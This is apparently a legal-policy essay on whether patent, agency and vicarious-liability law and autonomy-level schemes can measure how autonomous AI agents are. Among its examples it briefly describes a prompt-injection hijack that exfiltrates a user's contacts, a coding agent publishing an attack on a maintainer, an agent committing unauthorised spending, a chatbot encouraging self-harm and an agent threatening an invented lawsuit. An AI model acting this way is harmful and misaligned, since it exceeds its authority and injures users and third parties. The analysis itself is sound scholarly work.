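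Suppose she writes only, "Find a drug that shrinks this kind of tumour." The agent chooses the biological target, the structure and the method. She has stated a goal, which is not enough for conception. In 2024 the USPTO would probably have said that she had merely presented a problem. Under the 2025 guidance, she also has not conceived the compound when she gives the instruction, but it is less clear whether she can conceive it later by reading the result.

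Now suppose she gives the agent a molecular core that she discovered last year and knows to be active against the tumour. She asks it to find a side group that will stop the liver from breaking the molecule down. The two versions of the guidance treat this case differently. In 2024 the USPTO wrote that someone who develops an "essential building block" of an invention may have contributed significantly to it. It relied on *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), in which two scientists who had discovered how tumours hold back the immune system counted as joint inventors of a cancer treatment, although they had not thought of the treatment itself. The chemist's core might well have qualified. The ordinary standard for conception requires her to have the complete compound in mind, and she did not yet know the side group.

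Her position also depends on how her lawyer drafts the claims. If one claim covers the finished compound and another covers any use of the core against this tumour, she may have conceived the use but not the compound, even though the agent's work was the same for both claims.

Finally, suppose she draws the full structure, lists the steps for making it, and specifies the cells and doses for the test. If ordinary skill is enough to follow her instructions, she has conceived the compound and the agent only reduces it to practice. If the steps fail and the agent needs weeks of research to find a way to make the molecule, her idea was probably incomplete.

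These cases suggest that an evaluator could grade an agent by breaking its finished work into elements, as a patent claim does, and checking which of them the user had specified beforehand. An agent that had to fill in more of the elements decided more for itself. Unlike the copyright test, this method would give the user credit for plans and methods. The evidence would be easy to collect, since the instructions are already in writing. Weighing the elements would be harder. Choosing a biological target matters more than choosing a solvent, and applying the second Pannu factor, which compares a contribution with the whole invention, requires judgement about how much each element matters.

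A grade of this kind would still not measure what happens after the agent starts. With the first instruction, the chemist might sit beside the agent and approve every experiment, but oversight alone does not make her an inventor. With the third, she might leave for a month while the agent runs the laboratory by itself, and she would still be the inventor of the compound. The third case has the most human contribution when ranked by conception, but it could easily be the most autonomous when ranked by how much the agent does with nobody involved.

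### When nobody has the idea until the result appears

In chemistry and biology, even a detailed plan may not count as conception, because nobody can predict what it will produce. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), a scientist had altered yeast in the hope that it would make particles of a certain size. The Federal Circuit held that his hope was not conception, since he had no reasonable expectation that the yeast would do this. In such cases the courts apply the doctrine of simultaneous conception and reduction to practice, under which the inventor conceives the invention only when the experiment succeeds.

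The doctrine developed around people who ran experiments, or had assistants run them, and then saw the results. An agent can run an experiment and record the result before any person sees it. Suppose the chemist gives the first instruction and goes home. At three in the morning the robotic laboratory makes a compound that nobody expected to work, and the agent records that it kills tumour cells. Nobody has conceived the invention yet, because courts require someone to recognise and appreciate it, and an "unrecognized accidental creation" does not count. When the chemist reads the log at nine, she has a definite idea of the compound and could describe it in full.

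It is hard to say whether the chemist has conceived the compound. Under the 2024 guidance, a person who conducts a successful experiment with an AI system's output might be an inventor, but here the agent conducted the experiment. Recognising the value of an output was not necessarily enough. The 2025 guidance does not discuss the doctrine. If reading the log counts as conception, anyone who understands what an agent has found can pass the test, however little they did to find it, and the test stops tracking autonomy in the cases where agents are most autonomous. If it doesn't count, the compound has no inventor, which would at least reflect how little the chemist did.

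The result also depends on the technical field. An engineer who gives an agent complete drawings of a valve has usually conceived the valve before the agent starts, because valves mostly work as drawn. A chemist who writes equally detailed instructions may not conceive the invention until the experiment is done. Both agents might work alone overnight with the same freedom to act, but only the engineer would have conceived an invention before they started.

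## Agency and vicarious liability: did a person control how the work was done?

Supervision counts for much more in the law on who pays for harm than in patent law, where the chemist gets no credit for sitting beside her agent and approving each experiment. When a worker injures someone, a court deciding whether the employer must pay will often look at who had the right to direct how the work was done. That is close to what people mean by autonomy, so these tests look more promising as a measure than those in copyright and patent law.

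### Employees and contractors

American law treats someone who acts for a principal as an agent only if both agree to the arrangement and the principal has control (Geistfeld, 2024, *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*). A lawyer who settles a client's claim and a shop assistant who sells a coat are both agents. Because software has no legal standing, these rules apply to AI systems only by analogy or through the companies that supply them.

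Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the harm its employees do at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. If a company's own driver runs over a cyclist while making deliveries, the company normally pays. If the company hires a removal firm and that firm's driver hits the cyclist, the company normally pays nothing, because the removal firm is an independent contractor.

Under the control test, someone who controls only the result of the work has hired a contractor, while someone who can also control the "manner and means" of doing it has an employee. A homeowner who tells a painter which rooms to paint and in what colour controls the result. A decorating firm that also tells its painter when to start, which brushes to use and how long to wait between coats controls the manner and means.

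In practice, courts look at more than control. Section 220 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1958, lists ten factors. The last column of the table discusses whether each could help rank AI agents by autonomy.

| Factor | Points towards an employee | Use for ranking AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Control over details | The employer may dictate them | Close to autonomy |
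| Distinct occupation or business | The worker has none | None, since no AI agent has its own business |
| Local custom | Employers usually supervise such work | Some, as a guide to normal supervision |
| Skill required | Little | Closer to capability |
| Tools and place of work | The employer supplies them | Closer to agency, meaning what the agent can reach |
| Length of the relationship | Long | Little |
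| Method of payment | By time, not by the job | None |
| The employer's regular business | The work is part of it | None |
| The parties' own belief | They think it is employment | None |
| Whether the principal is in business | It is | None |

Most of the list describes an economic relationship, and section 220 gives no weights for the factors. Two workers with the same freedom can therefore fall into different categories because only one of them owns a van.

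Even the control factor is a poor measure of autonomy in one respect, because the law looks at the right to control, whether or not anyone uses it. Geistfeld explains that an employer's opportunity to control an employee is enough, even if the employer was not exercising control when the accident happened. The programmer who switched Claude Code to auto mode before lunch kept the right to interrupt it, change its instructions or shut it down, so the switch changed nothing under the control test. An evaluator would have to count the control people actually exercised, which a court treats as evidence of the right to control but does not require.

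Courts also disagree about how much control is enough. In *When Amazon Drivers Kill*, Cunningham-Parmeter calls control analysis notoriously indeterminate. Amazon delivers many packages through separate logistics companies, which employ the drivers. Amazon says it controls neither the companies nor the drivers, but it dictates the drivers' wages, vans, scanners and vests through its orders to the companies, and often allows less than two minutes per package. Some people injured by these vans have won early rulings against Amazon and others have lost. The cases had different facts and pleadings, so they don't cleanly test whether two judges would agree, but they don't suggest an alpha anywhere near 0.80.

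App-based work raises a further problem because the company's control over a worker rises and falls during the day. In *Bongiovi v. Pulla* (2024), a New York court accepted Uber's argument that it was not vicariously liable for a driver's crash. Uber had stressed that its drivers may work for rivals and turn down rides. But Russell (2026) points out in *What's the Gig?* that a driver who accepts a ride must go straight to a particular place, collect a passenger and drive to another. A single label for the whole relationship hides this change in control, and would also hide changes in how closely an AI agent is supervised over a day.

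According to Cunningham-Parmeter, American firms have tried for over a century to avoid liability by calling their workers contractors. A safety rule that used the same test would give AI companies a reason to choose contract terms and product settings that produce the classification they want.

### When the worker knows more than the employer

The classic English statement of the control test comes from *Yewens v Noakes* (1880), a tax case in which Lord Justice Bramwell defined a servant as someone whose master could command how he did his work. The test suited workshops where the master knew the trade better than his servants.

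The control test did not fit hospitals, because no hospital governor could tell a surgeon how to cut. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), the Court of Appeal held that the hospital was not liable for the negligence of surgeons, or of nurses while they were following a surgeon's orders in the operating theatre. Patients therefore had no claim against the hospital in the cases where its staff used the most judgement.

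The same court abandoned that position in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951). A man went into hospital for treatment of two stiff fingers. After an operation and about two weeks in a splint, he had four stiff fingers and a useless hand. The court held the hospital liable even though he could not say which doctor or nurse had been careless. Lord Justice Somervell observed that control over method could not be a universal test of employment, since nobody on shore tells a ship's captain how to sail. Lord Justice Denning went further. He said that employers often don't know enough to control how the work is done, and that they are liable because they chose the staff for the task and can dismiss them.

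A year later, Denning suggested asking whether a person's work is an integral part of the business. On this approach a ship's master is an employee, while the pilot who comes aboard to guide the ship into harbour is not. Both use a great deal of independent judgement, but only the master is part of the shipowner's organisation.

The UK Supreme Court extended vicarious liability beyond employment in the *Christian Brothers* case (2012). An institute of lay brothers had sent members to teach at a residential school, and former pupils said that brothers had abused them there. The brothers had no contract of employment with the institute and gave it their wages, but the court held that the relationship was "akin" to employment. Lord Phillips listed five reasons for making employers liable: they usually have the means to pay, the worker was acting on their behalf, the work was part of their business,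 they created the risk by giving the worker the job, and they had some control over the worker. He added that control today means that "the employer can direct what the employee does, not how he does it". In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), where a prisoner working in a prison kitchen injured the catering manager, Lord Reed called this degree of control "vestigial" and thought it would rarely matter by itself.

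*Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020) set a limit on vicarious liability. Barclays had sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations, and 126 people alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. The bank arranged the appointments and supplied the form he filled in. But he had other patients, took a fee for each report and could refuse the work, so the Supreme Court held that he was in business on his own account and that the bank was not liable. The doctor had already died and his estate had been distributed, so the claimants had nobody else to sue.

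American law reached a similar result by keeping the word "control" but broadening its meaning. A comment on section 220 says that a full-time cook is a servant even when everyone understands that the employer will not control the cooking.

This is the closest historical precedent for a system that uses its own judgement, but people could easily read too much into it. It establishes that an organisation can be legally responsible for work even if it neither chose nor understood the method. A deployer who argues that nobody could have told the agent how to do the job is making the hospital's argument from 1909, which courts later rejected.

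Vicarious liability survived because English judges moved away from control over method, the part of the test most like autonomy, and towards considerations such as who created the risk and whose business the work belonged to. A junior clerk and a brain surgeon are now both employees, with no difference in degree between them. The survival of liability therefore does not establish that a test of control can measure how autonomous a worker is.

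The judges in *Cassidy* could easily see that medical staff, not the hospital's managers, had decided how to treat the hand, but they thought this was the wrong reason to excuse the hospital from liability. The history therefore does not support the view that tests of control fail because nobody can separate one party's contribution from another's. An evaluator with a different purpose could still use the distinction the judges set aside, between choosing the task and choosing the method.

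The analogy with AI is also imperfect. A surgeon can be dismissed, lose their licence or be sued personally, and Denning relied on the threat of dismissal to explain why employers should pay. A deployer can withdraw an AI agent, but it is very unclear whether the prospect of withdrawal makes an agent more careful.

### Frolics and the employee's purpose

Employers are vicariously liable for harm their employees cause only if it falls within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse and cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London. The driver's employer said the cart had no reason to be there. The judge told the jury that the employer was liable if the driver had made a detour while on his employer's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30.

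Section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) makes the scope of employment depend on purpose. Employees act within it when they do work the employer assigned or follow a course of conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct not intended to serve any purpose of the employer. An act can fall within the scope even if the employer did not authorise it. In a Connecticut case that Russell describes, an off-duty YMCA employee assaulted a man who had fouled him, or another player, in a casual basketball game on the premises. The court let the claim against the employer proceed because the employee might have been motivated partly by his duty to keep order.

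Most American courts use some version of this motive test, though Geistfeld argues that it is vague and too narrow. It is vague because happier workers are more productive, so almost anything that makes an employee happier could serve the employer. It is too narrow because it leaves out whether the job made the harm possible. In a 2023 Utah case, a patient with chronic pain alleged that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. The job gave him that power over her, but his employer was not liable.

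*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) took another approach. A drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship at night turned some wheels on the wall of the floating dock where it lay. The dock's tanks flooded, and the ship slid off its blocks. The sailor had not meant to serve the Coast Guard, but Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable because crew members had to cross the dock to reach the ship, and it was foreseeable that one of them might damage it. If the sailor had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would not have been liable, because that risk had no particular connection to the ship.

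California and the Canadian Supreme Court have adopted similar tests, but most American courts have declined to. English courts look for a close connection between the wrong and the job, and the employee's purpose still matters. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published his colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge against the company.

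### What could replace purpose

A court can infer an employee's purpose from what the employee said, stood to gain or had done before. Whether an AI agent has purposes is disputed, and its written account of its reasons may not match what produced its behaviour. A scope rule for AI agents therefore probably needs a test other than purpose.

The simplest substitute for the worker's intention is the assigned task. Russell proposes that a gig company should be liable if the worker meant, at least in part, to complete the gig. Without intention, the test is whether the action was a step in carrying out the task. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect overdue invoices, and the agent threatens a customer with an invented lawsuit. The threat is a bad way of doing the assigned work, like the carter's detour, so it falls within the scope.

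This rule works less well when an agent malfunctions. If the same agent deletes the customer's records for no reason connected with the invoices, the deletion is not a step in the task, and the customer may go uncompensated. Deployers could also reduce their liability by describing tasks narrowly and forbidding everything else. Geistfeld quotes a similar objection, that companies liable only for wrongs they authorise would order everyone to behave lawfully and then deny liability for whatever went wrong.

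The other candidate is a test based on risk. Geistfeld proposes that when an employee acts for purely personal reasons, the employer should still be liable if the job raised the foreseeable risk of such misconduct above its level outside work. A court could apply this test without attributing a motive to the software. It would have to decide whether deploying the agent, with these tools and in this place, made this kind of harm more likely.

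The two substitutes give different results when an outsider hijacks an agent. Suppose an agent booking a hotel reads a web page containing hidden instructions, follows them, and sends its user's contact list to a stranger. The task rule would excuse the deployer because sending the list does nothing to book the hotel. The risk rule probably would not, since the deployer gave the agent both a browser and access to the contacts, and attacks of this kind are well known. The risk rule seems better for compensating victims. But very little that an AI agent does would count as a frolic under that rule, because nearly all of it results from someone deploying the agent, whereas a sailor has a life away from the ship.

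The old terms "command", "contract" and "frolic" may be the most useful part of agency law for someone designing autonomy levels. At the lowest level, command, a person directs the method. At the middle level, contract, the person sets the goal and the agent picks the method. At the highest level, frolic, the agent picks its own goal. The levels are in a sensible order, and an evaluator could look for each of them in a log.

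However, the middle step is so wide that it would include both an agent that works for 45 seconds between instructions and one that runs a laboratory for a month. The top step, a frolic, differs from the others because it measures whether the agent departed from what the principal wanted. Agents with little autonomy can do this too, so an agent that abandons its assigned goal within a minute while a person watches would rank above one that pursues its goal faithfully for weeks with nobody there.

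### *Mobley v. Workday*: software that takes part in a decision

The most important American case on AI and agency concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

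American discrimination statutes apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin held in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that they had delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. On this theory, the legal agent is Workday, and the software is the tool it uses to do the work.

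Judge Lin distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way" from software that takes part in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, then emails the rejections, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the email provider is the employer's agent, because the employer made the whole decision. According to Mobley, Workday's tools used machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others. One of his rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, and the judge thought it reasonable to infer that no person had been involved.

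She drew the line there to avoid a gap in liability. At the hearing she had described a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know it does this, so they do not intend to discriminate. If the vendor is not an agent, it seems nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

The order seems to provide the lowest step of an autonomy scale by separating tools that only apply criteria from tools that add something of their own and take part in a decision, but it provides no further steps. It treats recommending a candidate and rejecting one as the same kind of participation, although a recruiter may overrule a recommendation and may never see a candidate the software has rejected. Judge Lin also wrote that courts look at the function an employer delegates, not how the agent carries it out, and it made no difference to her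 whether software or a person went through the résumés.

The order only allowed the case to go ahead. The court took Mobley's allegations as true but dismissed his claims that Workday discriminated intentionally or acted as an employment agency. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* covers a June 2026 ruling that also let claims under Californian law proceed.

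More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the court on 10 November to break up that group and to reject the wider classes the plaintiffs want, which could include millions of applicants. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has yet proved that the tools discriminated against anyone.

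Workday argues that a court could judge agency only one job at a time, because each customer turns on and configures the features, and recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes from both. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the case. Workday has an obvious interest in making the question look unmanageable. But if the same software decides at one company and only advises at another, its part in the result has to be measured separately for each use, which requires records of what it did to each application.

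### Extending vicarious liability to AI

Workday is a company that people can sue, but some scholars would apply vicarious liability to the AI system's own conduct, with the system in the worker's place. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares an AI system, which has no money and cannot be sued, to a human worker who is too poor to pay damages ("judgment-proof"). Lior argues that in both cases the principal should pay, whether or not the principal was careless. The victim can do little to guard against the system, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it.

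Lior considers rival analogies, including products, animals and slaves, and argues that they all reduce to the same structure, in which a human is responsible for something that cannot be held responsible itself. The argument does not require the system to have much independence. Lior calls AI systems instruments and rejects holding them liable themselves.

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, gives the machine's independence a larger role. Negligence law compensates a victim only if some person created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. If a machine that learns from experience causes harm that neither its designer nor its user could have foreseen, the victim bears the loss. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, doesn't help the victim either, because a self-driving car may well be safer than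 a human driver.

Huberman therefore proposes a new legal category, the "pure legal agent", for machines that choose their own methods of reaching goals that people have set. Such a machine would have no rights or legal personality, but its deployer would be liable for wrongful harm it caused within the "scope of deployment". This would limit the deployer's liability as the scope of employment limits an employer's liability for human workers.

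One objection is that vicarious liability normally requires the worker to have committed a wrong, and software owes nobody a duty. Huberman responds by taking an "intentional stance" towards the machine, interpreting its behaviour as though it had aims and beliefs. A court could then compare a self-driving car's manoeuvre with what the court would expect of a human driver, without deciding whether the car has a mind. This seems workable for driving, which has long-established standards of care, but it would be harder for an agent doing work that no person has done at the same speed or scale.

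Lior's and Huberman's proposals could adopt only part of the existing law. Under the control test, a worker with enough freedom over how to do the work may be an independent contractor, and the person who hired the worker is then usually not liable. Applied literally to AI, that rule would reward deployers for supervising less, and a victim could not sue the contractor, because it would be software. Lior and Huberman avoid this by making the human principal or deployer liable no matter how freely the system chose its methods.

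Control would still help to identify the principal. An AI agent may have a developer, an owner and a user, and Lior would hold whoever controls it liable. But once a court had identified that person, the degree of control would not affect the amount owed. On Lior's account, an owner who approved every step and an owner who left the system running for a month would owe a victim the same damages for the same injury.

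## Proposals that link liability to levels of autonomy

Unlike Lior's proposal, some others would make responsibility depend on the degree of supervision, shifting it from one party to another as a system becomes more autonomous. Parliament has passed a law of this kind for cars in Great Britain, and that law is the main model for applying the idea to AI agents.

### The levels of driving automation

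The best-known scale is SAE International's engineering standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It sorts driving features into six levels according to who steers, brakes and accelerates, who watches the road, and who takes over when something goes wrong.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
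| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Drives, in limited conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives, in limited conditions, and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger |

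*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) cites these levels to show that a scale can anchor regulation. SAE International, however, describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively verify which level a feature belongs to. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore stays at Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still counts as the person ready to take over. A measure of autonomy in a given use would have to classify both cases differently.

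SAE International also calls the levels nominal, meaning that the numbers name categories and do not rank them by merit, sophistication or order of arrival. The person's share of the driving does shrink from Level 0 to Level 4. Between Levels 4 and 5 it stays the same, and only the range of roads and conditions grows. SAE acknowledges that the levels combine these two dimensions into one set of numbers. For example, an airport shuttle on an enclosed track can be Level 4, although a Level 3 car in open traffic and bad weather needs much more capable technology.

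### When responsibility leaves the driver

Under section 1 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment, not a person, controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. This definition is very close to autonomy as freedom from human involvement.

The Act moves responsibility in stages. The Secretary of State first authorises a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, in stated places and conditions, without anyone needing to monitor it. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. When the person in the driving seat switches on the self-driving feature, they become the "user-in-charge", someone who is in a position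 to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. From then on, they commit no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. If it runs a red light, the company may face regulatory penalties. Insurers compensate anyone the vehicle injures.

The user-in-charge still has to stay awake, insure the vehicle and make sure that children wear seat belts. Under section 48 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if the vehicle asks them to take over, their immunity ends when the time allowed for the handover runs out. Vehicles that can complete a whole journey without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator instead. These provisions were not yet in force a year after the Act passed, according to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, so there was no record of how well they worked.

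The Act does not use the SAE levels. It follows a 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. The commissioners accepted that automation is technically a continuum but argued that the law needs a clear line, because "humans either pay attention or they do not". They relied on research showing that people are bad at passively monitoring a machine. They drew the line at whether a person has to watch the road, and didn't try to separate Level 3 from Level 4. A person can be ready to respond without watching, just as someone can notice a fire alarm without monitoring it.

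British law therefore links responsibility to autonomy at one main threshold, with a further division between vehicles that need a user-in-charge and those that don't. The threshold depends on whether the vehicle needs supervision, even if someone supervises it anyway. A user who watches the road for the whole journey, ready to brake, is still the user-in-charge and keeps the immunity, although on the wording of section 1 the car may not be travelling autonomously.

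### Five levels for AI agents

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the think tank Interface, in cooperation with the Ada Lovelace Institute, extends the idea to AI agents. It proposes five levels, from simple to fully autonomous, based on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach.

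Liability stays largely with the user at the lowest levels of autonomy, and more of it falls on developers at the highest. Developers here include whoever built the underlying model and the software around it. The brief is inconsistent about where the shift begins. In its summary, responsibility starts to move at Level 3, but in its main text, responsibility stays with users up to Level 3 and moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5.

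The proposal is based on negligence law, which requires reasonable care, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the person could have done. Users can stop an agent's bad purchase if they approve each one, but not if they see only the monthly bill. Autonomy levels would help courts decide what to expect of each party. They could also change how companies design agents. Interface expects that developers might prefer Level 3 or 4 agents with built-in approval points if Level 5 agents exposed them to more liability.

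These are good reasons for a court to consider autonomy, but the proposal uses an agent's level to help decide who is liable, whereas anchoring a scale in law requires inferring the level from the court's decision. That inference fails because liability also depends on care and defects. If a court orders a developer to pay for an agent's mistaken purchase, the agent may have been highly autonomous, or it may have been a simple tool with a defect. An order against the user is just as ambiguous, because Interface proposes that users remain partly liable if they deploy a Level 5 agent carelessly, so that people can't escape liability by choosing the most autonomous agent available.

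Liu and colleagues' framework has the same difficulty, although it sets risk tiers for companies' agents and does not deal with liability. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues named after the user's role, from operator to observer, and puts any agent at the top level in the highest risk tier. But the person filling in the assessment selects the level, so the framework relies on someone already knowing how autonomous the agent is.

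Interface could answer that it never set out to measure autonomy. It acknowledges in its brief that putting the levels into practice is a key challenge. A stronger reply is that an evaluator can ignore the legal verdict and ask only the question behind it, whether the user was in a position to exercise control. The law can answer this for a car because control means controlling its motion, chiefly by steering, accelerating and braking. Interface asks whether researchers could define similar parameters for agents. Researchers would still have to write that list, which might include approving the plan, blocking a payment and halting the run. An agent's level would then depend on which of these the user could do.

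Writing that list would be difficult because driving is one bounded task, as Interface acknowledges. J3016 leaves out decisions about whether, when and where to travel because they belong to the user, though it notes that some fleets may automate them. A Level 5 car normally goes where someone sends it. Agents differ greatly in how far they choose their own subgoals and next tasks, so a scale modelled on driving would miss much of what makes some agents more autonomous than others.

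A car also has a fairly safe default, which is to stop. If the user-in-charge fails to take over, the English and Scottish Law Commissions expect the car to at least stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. But an AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database could do more damage than one that finishes the job badly.

One reply is that regulators can create boundaries where the work has none. The Act authorises particular features for particular places and conditions, so a car might have one feature for motorways and another for car parks. A regulator could approve an agent to match invoices with orders but not to pay them, and specify when it must hand over to a person. No such scheme exists for agents. It could suit agents with narrow jobs, but would help much less with general-purpose agents, which people value for handling tasks that nobody listed in advance.

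### Sorting the steps of a single run

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) classifies the stages of an agent's interaction with a person rather than giving the agent a single label. The framework draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains acting together in terms of plans that fit together. Yao uses this theory to find the point where the agent's actions departed from what the person had authorised, but does not claim that AI systems share plans with people in Bratman's full sense.

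There are three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. The table lists the two forms of collaborative planning separately.

| Interaction | Example | Law that would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls every step | A search query | Product defects and failure to warn |
| Collaborative planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | An agent arranges a speaking slot | The control test for independent contractors |
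| Collaborative planning: the AI advises and the person acts | Lawyers file a brief citing cases that ChatGPT invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot begins, unprompted, to encourage self-harm | Frolic, with strict product liability for the developer |

To classify a harmful step, a court would look in the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals. Yao gives it four questions:

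- Did a person set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared functions and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or legally binding?

One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 report in *The New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to pursue the objective Heyneman had set. If the log confirms that connection, the step counts as collaborative planning rather than drift, even though he never authorised it. A commitment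 that large should have triggered a request for confirmation, so the developer or deployer may be liable for leaving out a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay.

These questions come closer to what an autonomy scale needs than Interface's levels do, because they use recorded facts to assign a type before anyone decides who is liable. The answers also reflect the programmer's switch to auto mode, which is not a factor in the control test. Yao would treat the switch as the start of a new segment of the log, in which the user has relaxed control.

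A user who knowingly makes that choice could bear a larger share of the fault. Interface, by contrast, would generally shift responsibility towards the developer as the agent became more autonomous. A court could reconcile the two approaches by considering how well the user understood the choice and how well the developer had designed the safeguards. But the disagreement confirms that who pays is a poor guide to how autonomous the agent was.

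An agent can also change type during a run. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on GitHub and write blog posts, and had not reviewed the attack before it was published. Yao classifies the original delegation as collaborative planning, the writing of the attack as a shift towards drift, and its publication as collaborative planning again, because the operator had allowed the agent to publish posts.

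Yao regards mixed cases like this as a reason to classify individual steps, not as a failure of the framework. Cars also change level during a journey, but UN rules for automated lane-keeping systems require the car to record each time the system switches on or off. An agent's drift may leave no such record, so someone has to read its log and decide whether the attack still served the operator's objective. A lawyer could argue that the agent shamed the maintainer to get the code accepted, which would make the attack a badly chosen means rather than a new aim.

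The three types don't form an ordered scale, for the same reasons that command, contract and frolic don't. Collaborative planning is too wide a category, and drift is a departure from the person's aims. When a lawyer files a brief that an AI system drafted, the system may have shaped the whole argument without taking any action in the world, so it's unclear where it belongs in the order.

Yao could answer this by counting steps. Suppose an agent's log records 200 actions, of which the user dictated 40, the agent chose 155 as means to the user's goal, and 5 served an aim that nobody had set. An evaluator could compare these counts, and how long the agent worked between confirmations, with those from another run. This would rank runs better than a single label, but the evaluator would still need to weight the steps, as with the elements of an invention.

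Measuring autonomy with Yao's framework would take much more work than the use Yao has in mind, which is allocating fault for one harmful step. That use starts with the harm and traces it back through the log. Most runs harm nobody, so an evaluator would have to classify every step. Nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

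## Measuring autonomy directly: safety frameworks and agent evaluations

Yao's framework would allow an evaluator to count the steps in an agent's log. The evaluator could keep these counts and drop the legal categories, which is roughly what people who favour measuring autonomy directly propose. They would observe what agents and their users do, in tests and in ordinary use.

Direct evaluations can be run before a model is released. A court looks back at a finished picture, an invention or an injury and asks who supplied what, but a company has to decide which safeguards a model needs before customers have used it, when there is no finished result and no human share to measure. Researchers can also run the same agent on the same task fifty times, with and without a person's help, while a court sees a single accident. And researchers can count whatever they think matters, whereas a user's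 approvals don't count under copyright law, and rights that nobody exercises do count under the control test.

So far, though, much of what companies and researchers measure under the name of autonomy is really capability.

### Capability thresholds in safety frameworks

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the threshold closest to autonomy concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

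For acceleration to meet the threshold, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it has seen without them. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally combine to give a ninefold gain in a year, the threshold requires a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9).

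Anthropic's bar used to be lower. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had one threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. It also had an early checkpoint for models that could complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on their own. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

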